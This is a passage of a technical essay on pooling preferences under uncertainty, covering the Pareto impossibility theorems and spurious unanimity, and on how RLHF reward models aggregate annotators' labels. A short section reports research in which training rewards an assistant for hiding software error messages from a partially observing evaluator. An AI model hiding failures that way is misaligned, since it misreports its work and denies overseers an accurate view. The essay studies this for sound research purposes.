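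The same algebra applies to this family. The father sides with the children only if (2p − 1)(2w − 1) is below −1/4, where w is now Alice's weight and p is his probability that Alice does better. This requires him to care more about one child while expecting the other to do better. Overriding two pessimistic children seems at least as odd as forbidding a vote that two optimists want. But whether such agreements deserve respect is a separate question from whether a coherent group can honour them.

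### A state-independent ranking is enough for the conflict

A developer might reply that the group doesn't need to maximise expected utility, so long as it ranks outcomes consistently. Mongin and Pivato prove that this weaker demand already causes the trouble. In their framework each person receives a payoff of their own in each state, and any combination of payoffs is possible. Everyone prefers higher payoffs and has a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of prospects, but Mongin and Pivato don't assume that anyone maximises expected utility. Their Proposition 3 adds two conditions:

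- The group's ranking of outcomes exists in every state and is the same in all of them.
- The group satisfies the stronger form of ex ante Pareto.

It follows that the group and all the individuals have identical probabilities, which rules out any disagreement about the facts. They all maximise expected utility as well, and the group's utility for an outcome is the sum of the individuals' utilities, so ex post Pareto also holds.

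The reason is easiest to see when people do maximise expected utility. By the equation above, a gain to Ann in state s counts in proportion to w₁p₁(s), and a gain to Ben in proportion to w₂p₂(s). With equal weights, Ann counts nine times as much as Ben if Yes has the majority, and Ben counts nine times as much as Ann if No has it. When their payoffs can vary separately, the ranking of outcomes can be the same in every state only if the ratio p₁(s)/p₂(s) is too. Each person's probabilities add up to one, so the ratio must equal one in every state.

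If the ranking of outcomes may vary with the state, the conflict disappears. The sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities satisfies ex ante Pareto. It also satisfies ex post Pareto, because both have a positive weight in every state, so an outcome that is better for both always scores higher. But how the group ranks outcomes they disagree about now depends on the state. The four-number table puts a Yes victory above the compromise if Yes has the majority (0.4 against 0) and far below it if No does (−4.4 against 0), even though Ann and Ben each value a Yes victory the same in both states.

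*Preference aggregation under uncertainty* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2006) traces the clash to two of Savage's axioms, each incompatible on its own with strong Pareto (indifference plus the strict condition). P3 requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same whichever event occurs. P4 requires that the event a person would rather bet on not depend on the prize. The totals in the table violate both. Over the whole table, the compromise is better than a guaranteed victory for either side, so it can serve as the good prize in a bet. If the bad prize is a Yes victory, the group would rather receive the compromise in the state where No has the majority (a total of 0.4) than in the state where Yes has it (−4.4), as if it thought a No majority more likely. If the bad prize is a No victory, the totals swap, and the group seems to think a Yes majority more likely.

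So the group has no settled opinion about who would win. An entry of 0.4 could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 0.8, or 0.1 times 4, and the ranking doesn't determine which. Mongin regards this as a serious drawback and calls state-dependent rankings a mathematically trivial way out. Mongin also tried a theory by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind that lets utilities vary with the state but still identifies a definite belief, using what people would prefer if they held other, specified probabilities. If the Pareto condition applies to those hypothetical preferences too, much of the original problem returns. With two people, the group's probability for each state must match one of theirs, unless all the utilities coincide in that state. Mongin gives a three-person example with no dictator.

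Billot and Vergopoulos keep expected utility for the group by changing what the group's probabilities describe. Each state specifies what each person thinks will happen, and the group's probability for that state is the product of the individual probabilities. In the referendum example, the state in which Ann thinks Yes will win and Ben thinks No will win has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and both receive a utility of 1 there. The other three states bring each person's expected utility from the referendum down to 0.4. The method is formally coherent and respects unanimity, but it evaluates the referendum mainly by a case in which both sides win, so the 81% is not a forecast of any possible outcome.

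### How much depends on a rich set of prospects

The proof uses prospects that no annotator would see, such as one that delivers the Yes side's preferred outcome only when that side lacks a majority. A real dataset contains a finite number of comparisons, and a group belief and utility could respect every unanimous label in it without copying any one annotator. For example, p = w = 0.95 would meet this condition for the referendum alone.

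However, a few more comparisons quickly narrow the options. Suppose some changes to the town's budget matter equally to Ann and Ben. One scheme gives each of them a gain worth 9.5 if No has the majority and a loss worth 1 if Yes does. Ann expects 0.1 × 9.5 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.05 and Ben expects far more, so both accept. The group accepts only if its probability for Yes is below about 0.905. Both also accept the mirror-image scheme, which the group accepts only if that probability is above about 0.095. Now suppose the referendum comes with a campaign that imposes a loss worth 0.39 on each of them. Both still narrowly prefer the referendum to the compromise, but the group agrees only if (2p − 1)(2w − 1) exceeds about 0.797. Together, these three unanimous choices require more than 99% of the weight to go to one person.

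Ann and Ben accept the budget schemes because they want the same things, but they accept the referendum because they want opposite things and expect opposite results. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, explains the theorem's technical conditions in similar terms. Roughly, they guarantee that the Pareto principle covers at least one agreement of each kind, and the impossibility follows from applying it to both.

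If a developer's training data contained no such combination, the conflict would not arise on that data. But if the reward model is also meant to respect what annotators would unanimously prefer among new responses, the relevant prospects are everything the language model might write, which is a very rich set.

### Private payoffs and shared outcomes

Mongin and Pivato's assumption that each person's payoff can vary separately suits some questions, such as how to divide an inheritance, but not the referendum, whose result is the same for everyone. Annotators are often in the same position as the referendum's voters, because they judge advice that somebody else will follow.

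For two people this makes little difference, because lotteries over shared outcomes can separate their interests almost as well as private payoffs can. The earlier lottery, for example, left Ann indifferent and Ben 4 worse off. Mongin proves that utilities are independent in the required sense exactly when, for each person, there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

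With three outcomes, at most two utilities can be independent, and with two states, at most two beliefs can be, so neither of Mongin's assumptions can hold once Cara joins Ann and Ben. Likewise, the theorem in its strict form doesn't apply to thousands of annotators and a question with a handful of possible answers, and there may be solutions like the one with Cara. It would be a mistake to rely on them, because the weights have to fit people's beliefs and utilities on each question. Weights that make the rows proportional for a question about a referendum will not generally do so for one about a medical treatment, where the same people have different forecasts.

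### Dropping expected utility

Aggregation remains impossible under many theories that drop expected utility theory's requirement that people have an exact probability for everything. Economists speak of *ambiguity* when somebody can't or won't commit to a single probability, and they have many theories of how such a person might choose. Zuber, in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, tried to extend Harsanyi's theorem to a broad class of preferences that includes many of these theories, and found that aggregation is possible only when the individuals and the group all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs.

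Under some theories of ambiguity, ex ante Pareto implies dictatorship even if everyone has the same beliefs. Cautious people might judge each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities they consider possible, or by a fixed mixture of the lowest and the highest. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Hayashi showing this for societies in which everyone follows the first rule and for societies in which everyone follows the second.

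A more promising idea is to let people, and the group, decline to rank some options. In Truman Bewley's theory, each person has a set of probabilities and prefers one prospect to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the set. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) summarises a 2016 proof by Danan and colleagues that, with such preferences, the group's set of probabilities must lie inside the set of every person who has a positive weight. If Ann's set runs from 85% to 95% and Ben's from 5% to 15%, the sets don't overlap, so Ann or Ben must be given zero weight.

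If their sets overlap, both can count. But then they can't both prefer the referendum, since every probability in Ann's set would have to be above 5/6 and every one in Ben's below 1/6. So the theory lets both annotators count only when they could not have agreed on the referendum. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adopts a different pair of Pareto conditions and reaches an even less encouraging result, that one person dictates even when everybody has the same set of several probabilities.

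Nakamura's own theorem covers people who find some probabilities more plausible than others. Each person i has a function cᵢ(p) that is zero for the most plausible probabilities and larger for less plausible ones. A person finds one prospect at least as good as another if, for every p, its expected utility plus cᵢ(p) is at least the other's expected utility, so an implausible p can block the preference only if the expected loss under it is large. Nakamura assumes that for each person some pair of outcomes matters to that person alone. The Pareto principle then implies

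c₀(p) ≥ wᵢcᵢ(p)

for every person i and every p, where c₀ is the group's function. The group must find some probability most plausible, so c₀ is zero somewhere, and at that point cᵢ must be zero for everyone with a positive weight. All of those people must therefore share a most plausible probability. If Ann thought 51% the single most plausible chance of a Yes win and Ben thought 49%, and each regarded the other's figure as almost equally plausible, the group would still have to ignore one of them.

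## Agreement that rests on opposite reasons

Under the impossibility theorems, a developer must either give up a coherent pooled ranking or override some unanimous preferences. Most economists who discuss the theorems would override the preferences, because they think a group should be as rational as its members. In his paper on spurious unanimity, written in 1997 and published almost twenty years later, Mongin looked for a reason to override them that did not depend on group rationality. Unanimity is spurious when people agree on a choice because their opposed beliefs and opposed values cancel out, as Ann and Ben's do in the referendum. Mongin argues that such agreement does not bind anyone who has to decide on behalf of a group.

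### Mongin's argument

The argument concerns an observer who ranks options for society, such as a policy-maker. It has three premises:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
2. People's preferences between the options are not, taken by themselves, such reasons.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences between the options and on their own reasons for those preferences.

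The observer's reasons must therefore come from the individuals' reasons. Ann wants the referendum because she thinks Yes would probably win and that this would be good. Ben rejects both claims. To side with either of them, the observer would need a rule for settling the dispute, and the third premise rules out bringing one in from outside. So Ann and Ben's agreement doesn't commit the observer to favoring the referendum.

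The second premise is the surprising one, since many people find the Pareto principle obvious. Mongin argues that it gets its appeal from other principles that resemble it. Supporters of democracy believe that a government should do what its citizens unanimously decide, but people can vote for things they don't prefer. A candidate might win every vote even though some voters strategically backed the person they liked least. It also seems right to choose an option that improves everyone's life, but a smoker can prefer to keep smoking and be worse off for it. Without those connections to decisions and welfare, a preference may be no more than a taste. Someone's taste for books is not an argument for spending more on libraries, and Mongin doesn't think it becomes one when everybody shares it.

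These examples support a slightly weaker claim than the premise. They show that a taste doesn't settle what to do, and Mongin describes tastes as one consideration to weigh against others. If a shared preference carries even a little weight, it could decide the matter when the observer has no other considerations. The examples still support the claim that unanimity is not compelling, which is enough to defeat a principle that requires the observer to follow it every time.

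Mongin's own example is a proposed bridge between L, a poor country with old traditions of handicraft and farming, and T, its fast-modernising neighbour. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in so many people, products and techniques from T that L's way of life will disappear, and they are eager for that to happen. Everyone else in L thinks the country is too small to interest T's businesses. They expect the bridge to make life a little more convenient and leave the traditions they love intact. An international organisation would pay for the bridge, and everyone in L wants it. Mongin holds that the organisation should not base its case for funding on this agreement.

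Gilboa and colleagues make the same point with a duel, which is the source of Ann and Ben's utilities. Two gentlemen agree to fight, though either can back down, because each is confident of winning. They would not fight if their beliefs were similar, but ex ante Pareto still requires society to rank the duel above no duel. Gilboa and colleagues compare this to a 1968 example by Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers option a to option b, but the panel's average utilities and average probabilities favour b. Raiffa thought the averages gave the right answer.

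The same structure appears in ordinary politics. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines citizens who all want their state to leave a union, some because they expect independence to open the state to the world and others because they expect it to isolate the state. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) describe supporters and opponents of an amendment who both welcome a two-thirds rule for deciding it, because each camp believes that more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

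### How easily such cases arise

Mongin gives a recipe for producing them. Take two outcomes, c and c′, that two people rank in opposite ways. Take an event E that one of them thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Prospect a yields c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't, and prospect b yields the reverse. For each person i, a little algebra gives

Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(b) = (2pᵢ(E) − 1) · (uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′))

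Both factors are positive for the person who likes c and expects E, and both are negative for the other person. The product is therefore positive for each of them, so both people prefer a.

In the referendum example, let a give victory to the side with a majority and b give it to the side without one. Ann prefers a by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and Ben prefers it by (−0.8) × (−6) = 4.8. If their forecasts for Yes were 51% and 49% instead of 90% and 10%, they would both still prefer a, but by 0.12.

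The recipe also works when both people's probabilities are on the same side of 50%. Suppose Ann puts the chance of a Yes majority at 62% and Ben puts it at 60%. Add a spinner that both agree has an 82% chance of landing on red, whatever happens in the vote. Ann now gives the combined event "Yes majority and red" a probability of 0.62 × 0.82, or about 50.8%, and Ben gives it 49.2%, so their probabilities are on opposite sides of 50% as before. Savage's axioms guarantee that events can always be divided finely enough for this. So in his framework, if two people's beliefs differ at all and they rank one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity.

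However, the prospects in this construction are artificial, and it doesn't show how often people's real agreements are spurious. For a particular pair of options, such as the referendum and the compromise, a small disagreement may not be enough to produce a spurious agreement.

Spurious agreement can arise even when people don't assign exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* describes two politicians who can reach such an agreement even though both consider the same range of probabilities possible, from 0.2 to 0.8.

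### What the argument leaves open

Everyone in these examples can be rational. Mongin assumes ideally reflective people who can state their reasons, and attributes the problem to how those reasons are distributed across society. The option everyone wants may still be a good one. Gilboa and colleagues say they object only to using the agreement to justify the duel, not to the duel itself.

*Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) illustrates the difference with a choice between a safe option worth 0 to everybody and a gamble that gives one person 20 and the other −10, depending on the state. Each person thinks the state that favours them has a 60% chance, so each values the gamble at 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Their agreement is spurious, but their utilities add up to 10 in either state, so an observer who weights them equally will choose the gamble whatever the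 observer believes. The same observer will refuse in the duel and the referendum, where the utilities add up to −4, because the observer decides by these sums and not by whether the people agree.

Facts and values are separate questions, so the observer could accept one person's beliefs and the other's values. Ann and Ben's agreement on the referendum therefore settles the matter only if the observer has to accept one person's beliefs and values together. Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, discusses a proposal by the philosopher Isaac Levi to evaluate options under every such combination. Either person's own beliefs and values favour the referendum, but it is worth −4.4 under either of the mixed pairs.

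Mongin also applies the argument to a version of the story without uncertainty, in which everybody knows that the bridge will end L's traditional way of life and make the poor better off. The "cynics" want the traditional way of life to end but would rather the poor didn't gain, because they worry that the poor will then demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to gain but would rather keep the traditional way of life. Both groups still think the two effects together are worth having. Mongin thinks the observer doesn't have to follow this agreement either.

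This is much harder to accept. Both groups know exactly what they are getting, neither will be disappointed, and every weighted sum of their utilities favours the bridge. Many political bargains work this way. But none of the three premises is about uncertainty, so anyone who thinks the cynics and sentimentalists should get their bridge has to reject part of the argument and find a different fault in the referendum.

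Mongin and Pivato report a standard objection to ex ante Pareto, that it extends people's authority from values to facts. An observer may have to take Ann's values as given, but can challenge her forecast with evidence. Her forecast and Ben's also can't both be good estimates of the same vote. Gilboa and colleagues blame contradictory beliefs too. Such contradictions seem a safer basis for distrusting the agreement than a general rule that people must agree for the same reasons.

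The general rule is also difficult to apply, because people who share a reason may hold it on different grounds. In another of Dietrich's examples, everyone opposes Brexit because they believe it would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. If unanimity counted only when people agreed on every underlying reason, it would rarely count.

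### Consent, politics and trade

The duel shows the best case for respecting such agreements. Two adults have considered a risk to their own lives and accepted it. An official who stops them replaces their forecasts with another, and can't justify this to either man in terms he accepts, since each expects to be worse off as a result. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, describes a common view of autonomy on which people should be free to be the primary judges of how their own lives go, and this is one source of the requirement to get their consent. That freedom should presumably cover judgments about what is likely to happen as well as about what they want. Mistaken beliefs don't obviously remove a person's autonomy either. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues against the widespread belief that a patient's autonomy over a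 decision suffers when the patient is ignorant or misinformed.

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), explains that effective consent releases other people from duties they would otherwise owe. The duellists' consent might therefore remove the official's reason for stopping them. But ex ante Pareto requires the official to judge the duel the better option, and consent gives no reason to do so. A legislator could consistently permit duels and hope that nobody fights one. Even when consent is treated only as permission, we sometimes need to examine what led the person to give it. The essay's hard case is a person who gives away a treasured ornament out of altruism, having grown up in a family that punished them for every wish of their own.

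The political version of the defence is stronger. Citizens often support the same law for different reasons, and a government would seem undemocratic if it refused to build a bridge everyone had voted for because the voters' reasons conflicted. Mongin largely concedes this. He treats democratic sovereignty as a principle about decisions, and doubts that spurious agreement is serious enough to call that principle into question. A unanimous vote may therefore oblige the government to build the bridge even if unanimous preferences would not.

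Disregarding agreements based on opposed forecasts would also remove the usual justification for many ordinary transactions, since people often buy and sell shares because their forecasts differ. Mongin and Pivato point out that economists who endorse financial markets in general implicitly rely on ex ante Pareto.

Critics answer by singling out pure bets. Suppose Ann and Ben bet £100 on the vote. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = £80, yet whoever wins, their combined gain is zero. Several economists whom Mongin and Pivato cite would regulate trades driven only by differences in belief, and Nakada and colleagues mention a 2018 analysis by Blume and others that found potential social benefits from restricting trade when beliefs differ. But regulators may find it hard to separate speculative trades from others. Mongin and Pivato describe a paradox due to Crès and Tvede, in which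 a regulator who deals consistently with several related non-speculative trades ends up authorising the speculative ones too. The objection from trade therefore still has some force. Like the argument from consent, though, it mainly supports letting people trade, and one can do that without believing that every trade leaves both sides better off.

### Is there ever a final outcome?

Another defence of ex ante Pareto is that the alternative, the ex post criterion, seems to need outcomes with no uncertainty left in them. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, show that describing the same choice in more detail can reverse the group's preference, and that further detail may keep reversing it.

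Hild illustrates added detail with a board of directors deciding whether to build a factory in Europe. A rough analysis treats owning the factory as an outcome. A finer one separates owning it while the euro rises against the dollar from owning it while the euro doesn't, and a still finer one separates cases by how far the euro moves. At each step an outcome becomes a prospect, and what looked like a director's utility turns out to combine further beliefs and utilities. Hild requires that the extra detail leave each director's probabilities and expected utilities for the original options unchanged, but the group's choice can still change.

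The referendum example can be made to flip in this way. If we treat "holding a referendum" as a single outcome, Ann and Ben each value it at 0.4. If we treat a Yes win and a No win as separate outcomes, Ann's and Ben's utilities add up to −4 in both cases. We can divide each win further by whether it lasts or a later parliament reverses it. Suppose Ann thinks a Yes win has a 10% chance of lasting, and values a lasting win at 10 and a reversed one at 0, which still averages to 1. Ben thinks it has a 90% chance of lasting, and values a lasting win at −6 and a reversed one at 4, which still averages to −5. If a No win is the mirror image, their utilities add up to 4 in all four cases.

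| Outcomes distinguished | Ex post score of the referendum | Sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| A referendum takes place | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yes wins or No wins | −4 | 0.8 |
| The victory lasts or a later parliament reverses it | 4 | 0.8 |

With equal weights and the compromise still at 0, the ex post criterion switches from the referendum to the compromise and back as detail is added. The ex ante sum stays the same because neither person's expected utility changes. According to *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, every Pareto-optimal rule that pools utilities separately from beliefs is unstable in this way. Mongin calls the general criticism "powerful", and Mongin and Pivato accept that ex ante Pareto may win in the end simply because it has no genuine ex post rival.

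Two points Dietrich makes about pooling beliefs suggest a reply. An ideal rational agent has beliefs about a fixed set of states that already include every relevant detail, so there is a final description and no flipping. Real people have no such set, but their own preferences are not stable either. Someone who starts thinking about a new possibility usually revises some old beliefs as well. Once Ann wonders whether a Yes victory would last, she may no longer value it at 1, and the ex ante sum would then change too.

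The ex post ranking flips because each new row of the table reveals a disagreement that the row above concealed. An observer who cares about people's reasons should be willing to revise the ranking on learning more about them. The ex ante sum stays the same because it does not depend on those reasons. Hild and colleagues' result is therefore a serious problem for anyone who presents an ex post ranking as final, but it gives little support to the claim that Ann and Ben's agreement is binding.

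But it causes some trouble for Mongin. Whether an agreement counts as spurious also depends on the level of detail, since two people who seem to share a belief and a value may, on closer inspection, disagree about both.

### Annotators who judge for other people

Mongin, Gilboa and colleagues, and Hild wrote about citizens, duellists and company directors. None of them extends the arguments to annotators, and whether they extend depends mostly on who bears the consequences. If a community follows the chatbot's advice and holds a referendum, Ann and Ben lose nothing by having misjudged how the vote would go, unless they live there.

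The defence based on consent mostly fails here because Ann and Ben are judging an answer meant for someone else. Autonomy gives them a special say over their own lives, but it doesn't let them release the developer from duties owed to the user or the user's neighbours. The user's autonomy supports telling the user that the advice depends on an uncertain forecast, rather than deferring to the forecasts of two strangers. The defence based on trade fails for a similar reason, because annotators stake nothing of their own on being right.

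The democratic defence might apply if annotators represented the public, the role Coyne calls authority. But they would have to know they were deciding on others' behalf, and someone would have to choose them for that purpose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting data labelers was agreement with its own researchers. This is a poor way to find representatives of the public, though it is a sensible way to find people who will extend the researchers' judgment.

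If annotators serve as a source of evidence, their disagreement about the facts is a reason for caution. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers experts who have the same tastes and agree that a prospect is worth 100, but reach that figure from different beliefs. A decision-maker may reasonably doubt the consensus and take a safe option instead. The paper finds that unanimity is more persuasive when the decision-maker has enough confidence in the panel.

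Mongin's argument applies to reward models better than the replies to it do. He assumes that people have considered preferences with reasons behind them, and the case against relying on unanimous labels is even stronger if annotators lack such preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses range from stable preferences to answers with no underlying preference, so two matching labels may not reflect an agreement.

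His third premise, however, barely constrains a developer. It limits the observer to the individuals' own preferences and reasons, which is why the observer gets stuck. A developer who doubts that Ann and Ben can both be right about the vote can check the opinion polls.

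## What a pooled reward model learns from comparison labels

A developer would check Ann's and Ben's forecasts against the polls only after noticing that their labels depended on those forecasts, which the training data doesn't show. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis often include timestamps but usually contain no direct measure of the annotator's state or of what they had seen before. Ann's and Ben's labels look identical in such a dataset.

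### A label on uncertain advice is an ex ante preference

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the evaluator's belief into the standard choice formula. Their evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers observation o to observation o′ with probability

σ(β · (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

where G is the value of what really happened, σ is the Bradley–Terry model's logistic function, and β is the evaluator's reliability. The expectation uses the evaluator's own belief, which need not be accurate. In their example an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the evaluator takes silence as a good sign, standard training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

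An annotator comparing two pieces of advice is in the same position, except that the hidden part is in the future. The expectation is then the annotator's subjective expected utility Vᵢ, and the label indicates, with some noise, which response has the higher Vᵢ.

Annotators' beliefs can affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The better choice depends on how well the car will drive, so two people who both want it to arrive intact can label the pair differently. In the paper's human study, priming people to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their labels.

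### The referendum under Bradley–Terry

Suppose Ann and Ben label many comparisons, with β set to 1. Besides the referendum (A) and the compromise (B), they see two responses that involve no uncertainty. One advises the legislature to grant the Yes side's demands without a vote, and the other to grant the No side's. The pooled score of each response relative to the compromise is the log odds of the share of labels it wins.

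| Response compared with the compromise | Ann prefers it | Ben prefers it | Pooled share | Pooled score | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Yes side gets its way | 73.1% | 0.7% | 36.9% | −0.54 | −2 |
| No side gets its way | 0.7% | 73.1% | 36.9% | −0.54 | −2 |

The referendum must end in one of the two victories, and each scores −0.54, which is below the compromise. Yet the referendum itself scores above the compromise. These scores are inconsistent whatever the probability of each victory, since any average of −0.54 and −0.54 is −0.54. A language model trained on them would learn to recommend the referendum. If a community took that advice, the same scores would rank the result below the compromise it had given up, whichever side won.

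The pattern persists if Ann and Ben also compare the referendum with each victory directly, although no set of scores then fits all the labels exactly. With equal numbers of labels on all six pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.30 for the referendum and about −0.49 for each victory.

The conflict also doesn't depend on using Bradley–Terry. It is sharper in the last column of the table, where a gamble is worth 0.40 on average even though every possible result is worth −2. This conflict is an instance of the impossibility theorem. The gap between −0.54 and −2 is a separate issue, because it would arise even if nobody were uncertain about anything.

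### Different beliefs and values behind the same labels

An annotator who thought Yes and No were equally likely to win, and who valued a Yes win at 1.8 and a No win at −1, would value the referendum at 0.4. Ann also values it at 0.4, so both would label it the same way.

More comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily help. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states the general problem. Take any belief p that gives every state some chance, and any other such belief p̃. Rescale the person's utilities state by state:

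ũ(x, s) = [p(s) / p̃(s)] · u(x, s)

The probabilities cancel, so every prospect keeps its expected utility and preferences stay the same. If Ann's belief is replaced with 50%, the rescaling multiplies all her utilities by 1.8 in the state where Yes has a majority and by 0.2 in the state where No does. A complete record of her preferences would fit both someone who is confident that Yes would win and someone who is unsure but cares nine times as much about what happens if Yes has the majority.

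The usual solution is to assume that utilities don't depend on the state. Savage, who made this assumption in his theory, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better turned up. Tsakas's example shows how the assumption can affect the beliefs we infer from choices. A paralyzed man may recover, and his wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money would be worth twice as much to her if he recovered, the same indifference implies about 82%.

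The assumption may also fail in the referendum, because Ann might value a Yes victory imposed against a No majority much less than a victory at the polls.

### What would separate them

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer people's aims from sequences of choices. Without restrictions, the beliefs and rewards contain more unknown numbers than the choice probabilities can determine. The survey describes several ways to add the missing information:

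- **Known rewards.** Researchers could estimate what professional tennis players believed about their serves because it was safe to assume that the players wanted to win the game.
- **Correct beliefs.** The analyst assumes that people's probabilities match the real ones, estimates those from data, and solves for the rewards.
- **An anchor.** The analyst assumes the reward of one action in each situation. If that guess is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behavior perfectly and then mispredict behavior in new conditions.
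- **Several environments.** Watching the same person where actions have different consequences can identify the rewards up to a constant.

Assuming correct beliefs is hopeless for Ann and Ben, because 90% and 10% can't both be right.

State-independent utility works better if the developer has each person's labels for sure results as well as for the gamble. Ann's own labels give the Yes victory a score of 1, the No victory −5 and the referendum 0.4. Her probability p must satisfy 1 × p − 5 × (1 − p) = 0.4, so p is 90%. The developer doesn't need to know her β, because it multiplies all three scores and cancels. The same calculation on the pooled scores has no solution.

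In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) proposes a method for cases where state-independence is doubtful. The analyst adds a second uncertain fact, a *proxy*, that the person has no stake in once the original question is settled. Suppose a pollster reports a Yes lead, and Ann knows there is a 50% chance that the pollster made the figures up. Once the vote is over, she doesn't care whether the poll was genuine, so her bets about the poll reveal her beliefs without distortion. Say she gives a 48% chance that it was invented if Yes wins and an 80% chance if No wins. Weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, these average to 50% only if she now gives Yes a 93.75% chance. The chance she gives Yes if the poll was invented, which is the same as the chance she gave it before hearing of the poll, is then 0.48 × 0.9375 / 0.5 = 90%. Tsakas points out that once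 the belief is known, ordinary choices are enough to determine the utilities.

### Modeling what evaluators believe

Lang and his co-authors start from the other end and ask what a developer could learn if the evaluator's belief were already known. Even then, Lang and colleagues prove, feedback may leave the values undetermined. In the referendum, knowing Ann's 90% tells the developer only that

0.9 × u(Yes) + 0.1 × u(No) = 0.4

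and adding 1 to the first utility while subtracting 9 from the second changes nothing. Their term for the set of changes that no comparison could detect is the *ambiguity*.

A second gamble with different odds removes the ambiguity here. Suppose another response advises holding the vote in five years, when Ann thinks Yes would have only a 60% chance. She values that at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4. Combined with the equation from the first gamble, this leaves only one solution, in which Yes is worth 1 to her and No is worth −5. Lang and Forré (2025) generalize this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe a belief as a list of how strongly the evaluator thinks each relevant feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if adding and scaling the evaluator's beliefs about the things they see can produce every combination of features that can really occur.

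Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred values. If the developer thinks Ann's 90% is 88%, the two equations give 1.17 and −5.26, which are close to her actual values. But a large error can reverse the inferred preference. A developer who assumes 50% gets −8.6 for a Yes win and 9.4 for a No win, and concludes that Ann prefers a No win.

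Lang and colleagues ran small experiments with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the software example. Standard fitting led to the wrong policy in all four, and fitting that accounted for the evaluator's belief led to the right one in three. The remaining ambiguity explains the failure in the fourth. Theory also predicted ambiguity in one of the three successful versions, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

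Nobody can write down a real evaluator's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. They accept a substitute belief model if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity itself. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Both papers consider only a single evaluator. To apply them to a panel, a developer would need separate belief models for Ann and Ben, and would need to know which of them gave each label.

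*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a way to learn an annotator's rewards without knowing their beliefs. Annotators compare short stretches of an agent's behavior. Each stretch is scored by the sum of the rewards for the steps shown, plus a number V for how promising the final position looks to the annotator. Someone who wrongly thinks that a robot leaving a grid on the left reappears on the right will like stretches that end at the left edge. A model without V may conclude that the person likes the left edge for its own sake. Including V captures the effect of the mistaken belief separately, so the model still learns the correct rewards. The paper's theorem assumes that a reward function describes the person's preferences over complete futures, and that the person judges each stretch by imagining that things continue in one fixed way, in which the starting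 point makes no difference in the long run.

This seems hard to apply to written advice. An annotator reading a response that recommends a referendum sees none of the consequences, so almost everything they think about the response would go into V.

The most recent theoretical work, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, covers a learner that must estimate the hidden facts itself. The learner fits a model of how hidden states change and produce observations, uses it to form beliefs, and then fits Bradley–Terry rewards to features computed from those beliefs. The bound on the reward error has three parts, which are sampling error, error from the inexact belief model, and bias from the regularization that keeps the estimate stable. More comparisons drive the sampling error toward zero but don't correct the belief model.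 The result assumes finitely many states, a learned model already close to the truth, and an environment where the influence of past states fades quickly enough that errors in the beliefs don't build up. The analysis models only the learner's beliefs, and doesn't recover annotators' private forecasts if they differ from the learner's and from each other.

### Win rates instead of average utility

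The second failure can occur without uncertainty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the learned reward as partially identified and "aggregation-dependent", and these are separate problems. Ann and Ben know exactly what a Yes victory imposed by the legislature would bring. Their average utility for it is −2, but its pooled score is −0.54.

This is because pooling averages the annotators' *choice probabilities*. Ben already rejects a Yes victory more than 99% of the time, so a stronger dislike would barely change his labels. If he valued a Yes victory at −500 instead of −5, the pooled score would fall only to −0.55.

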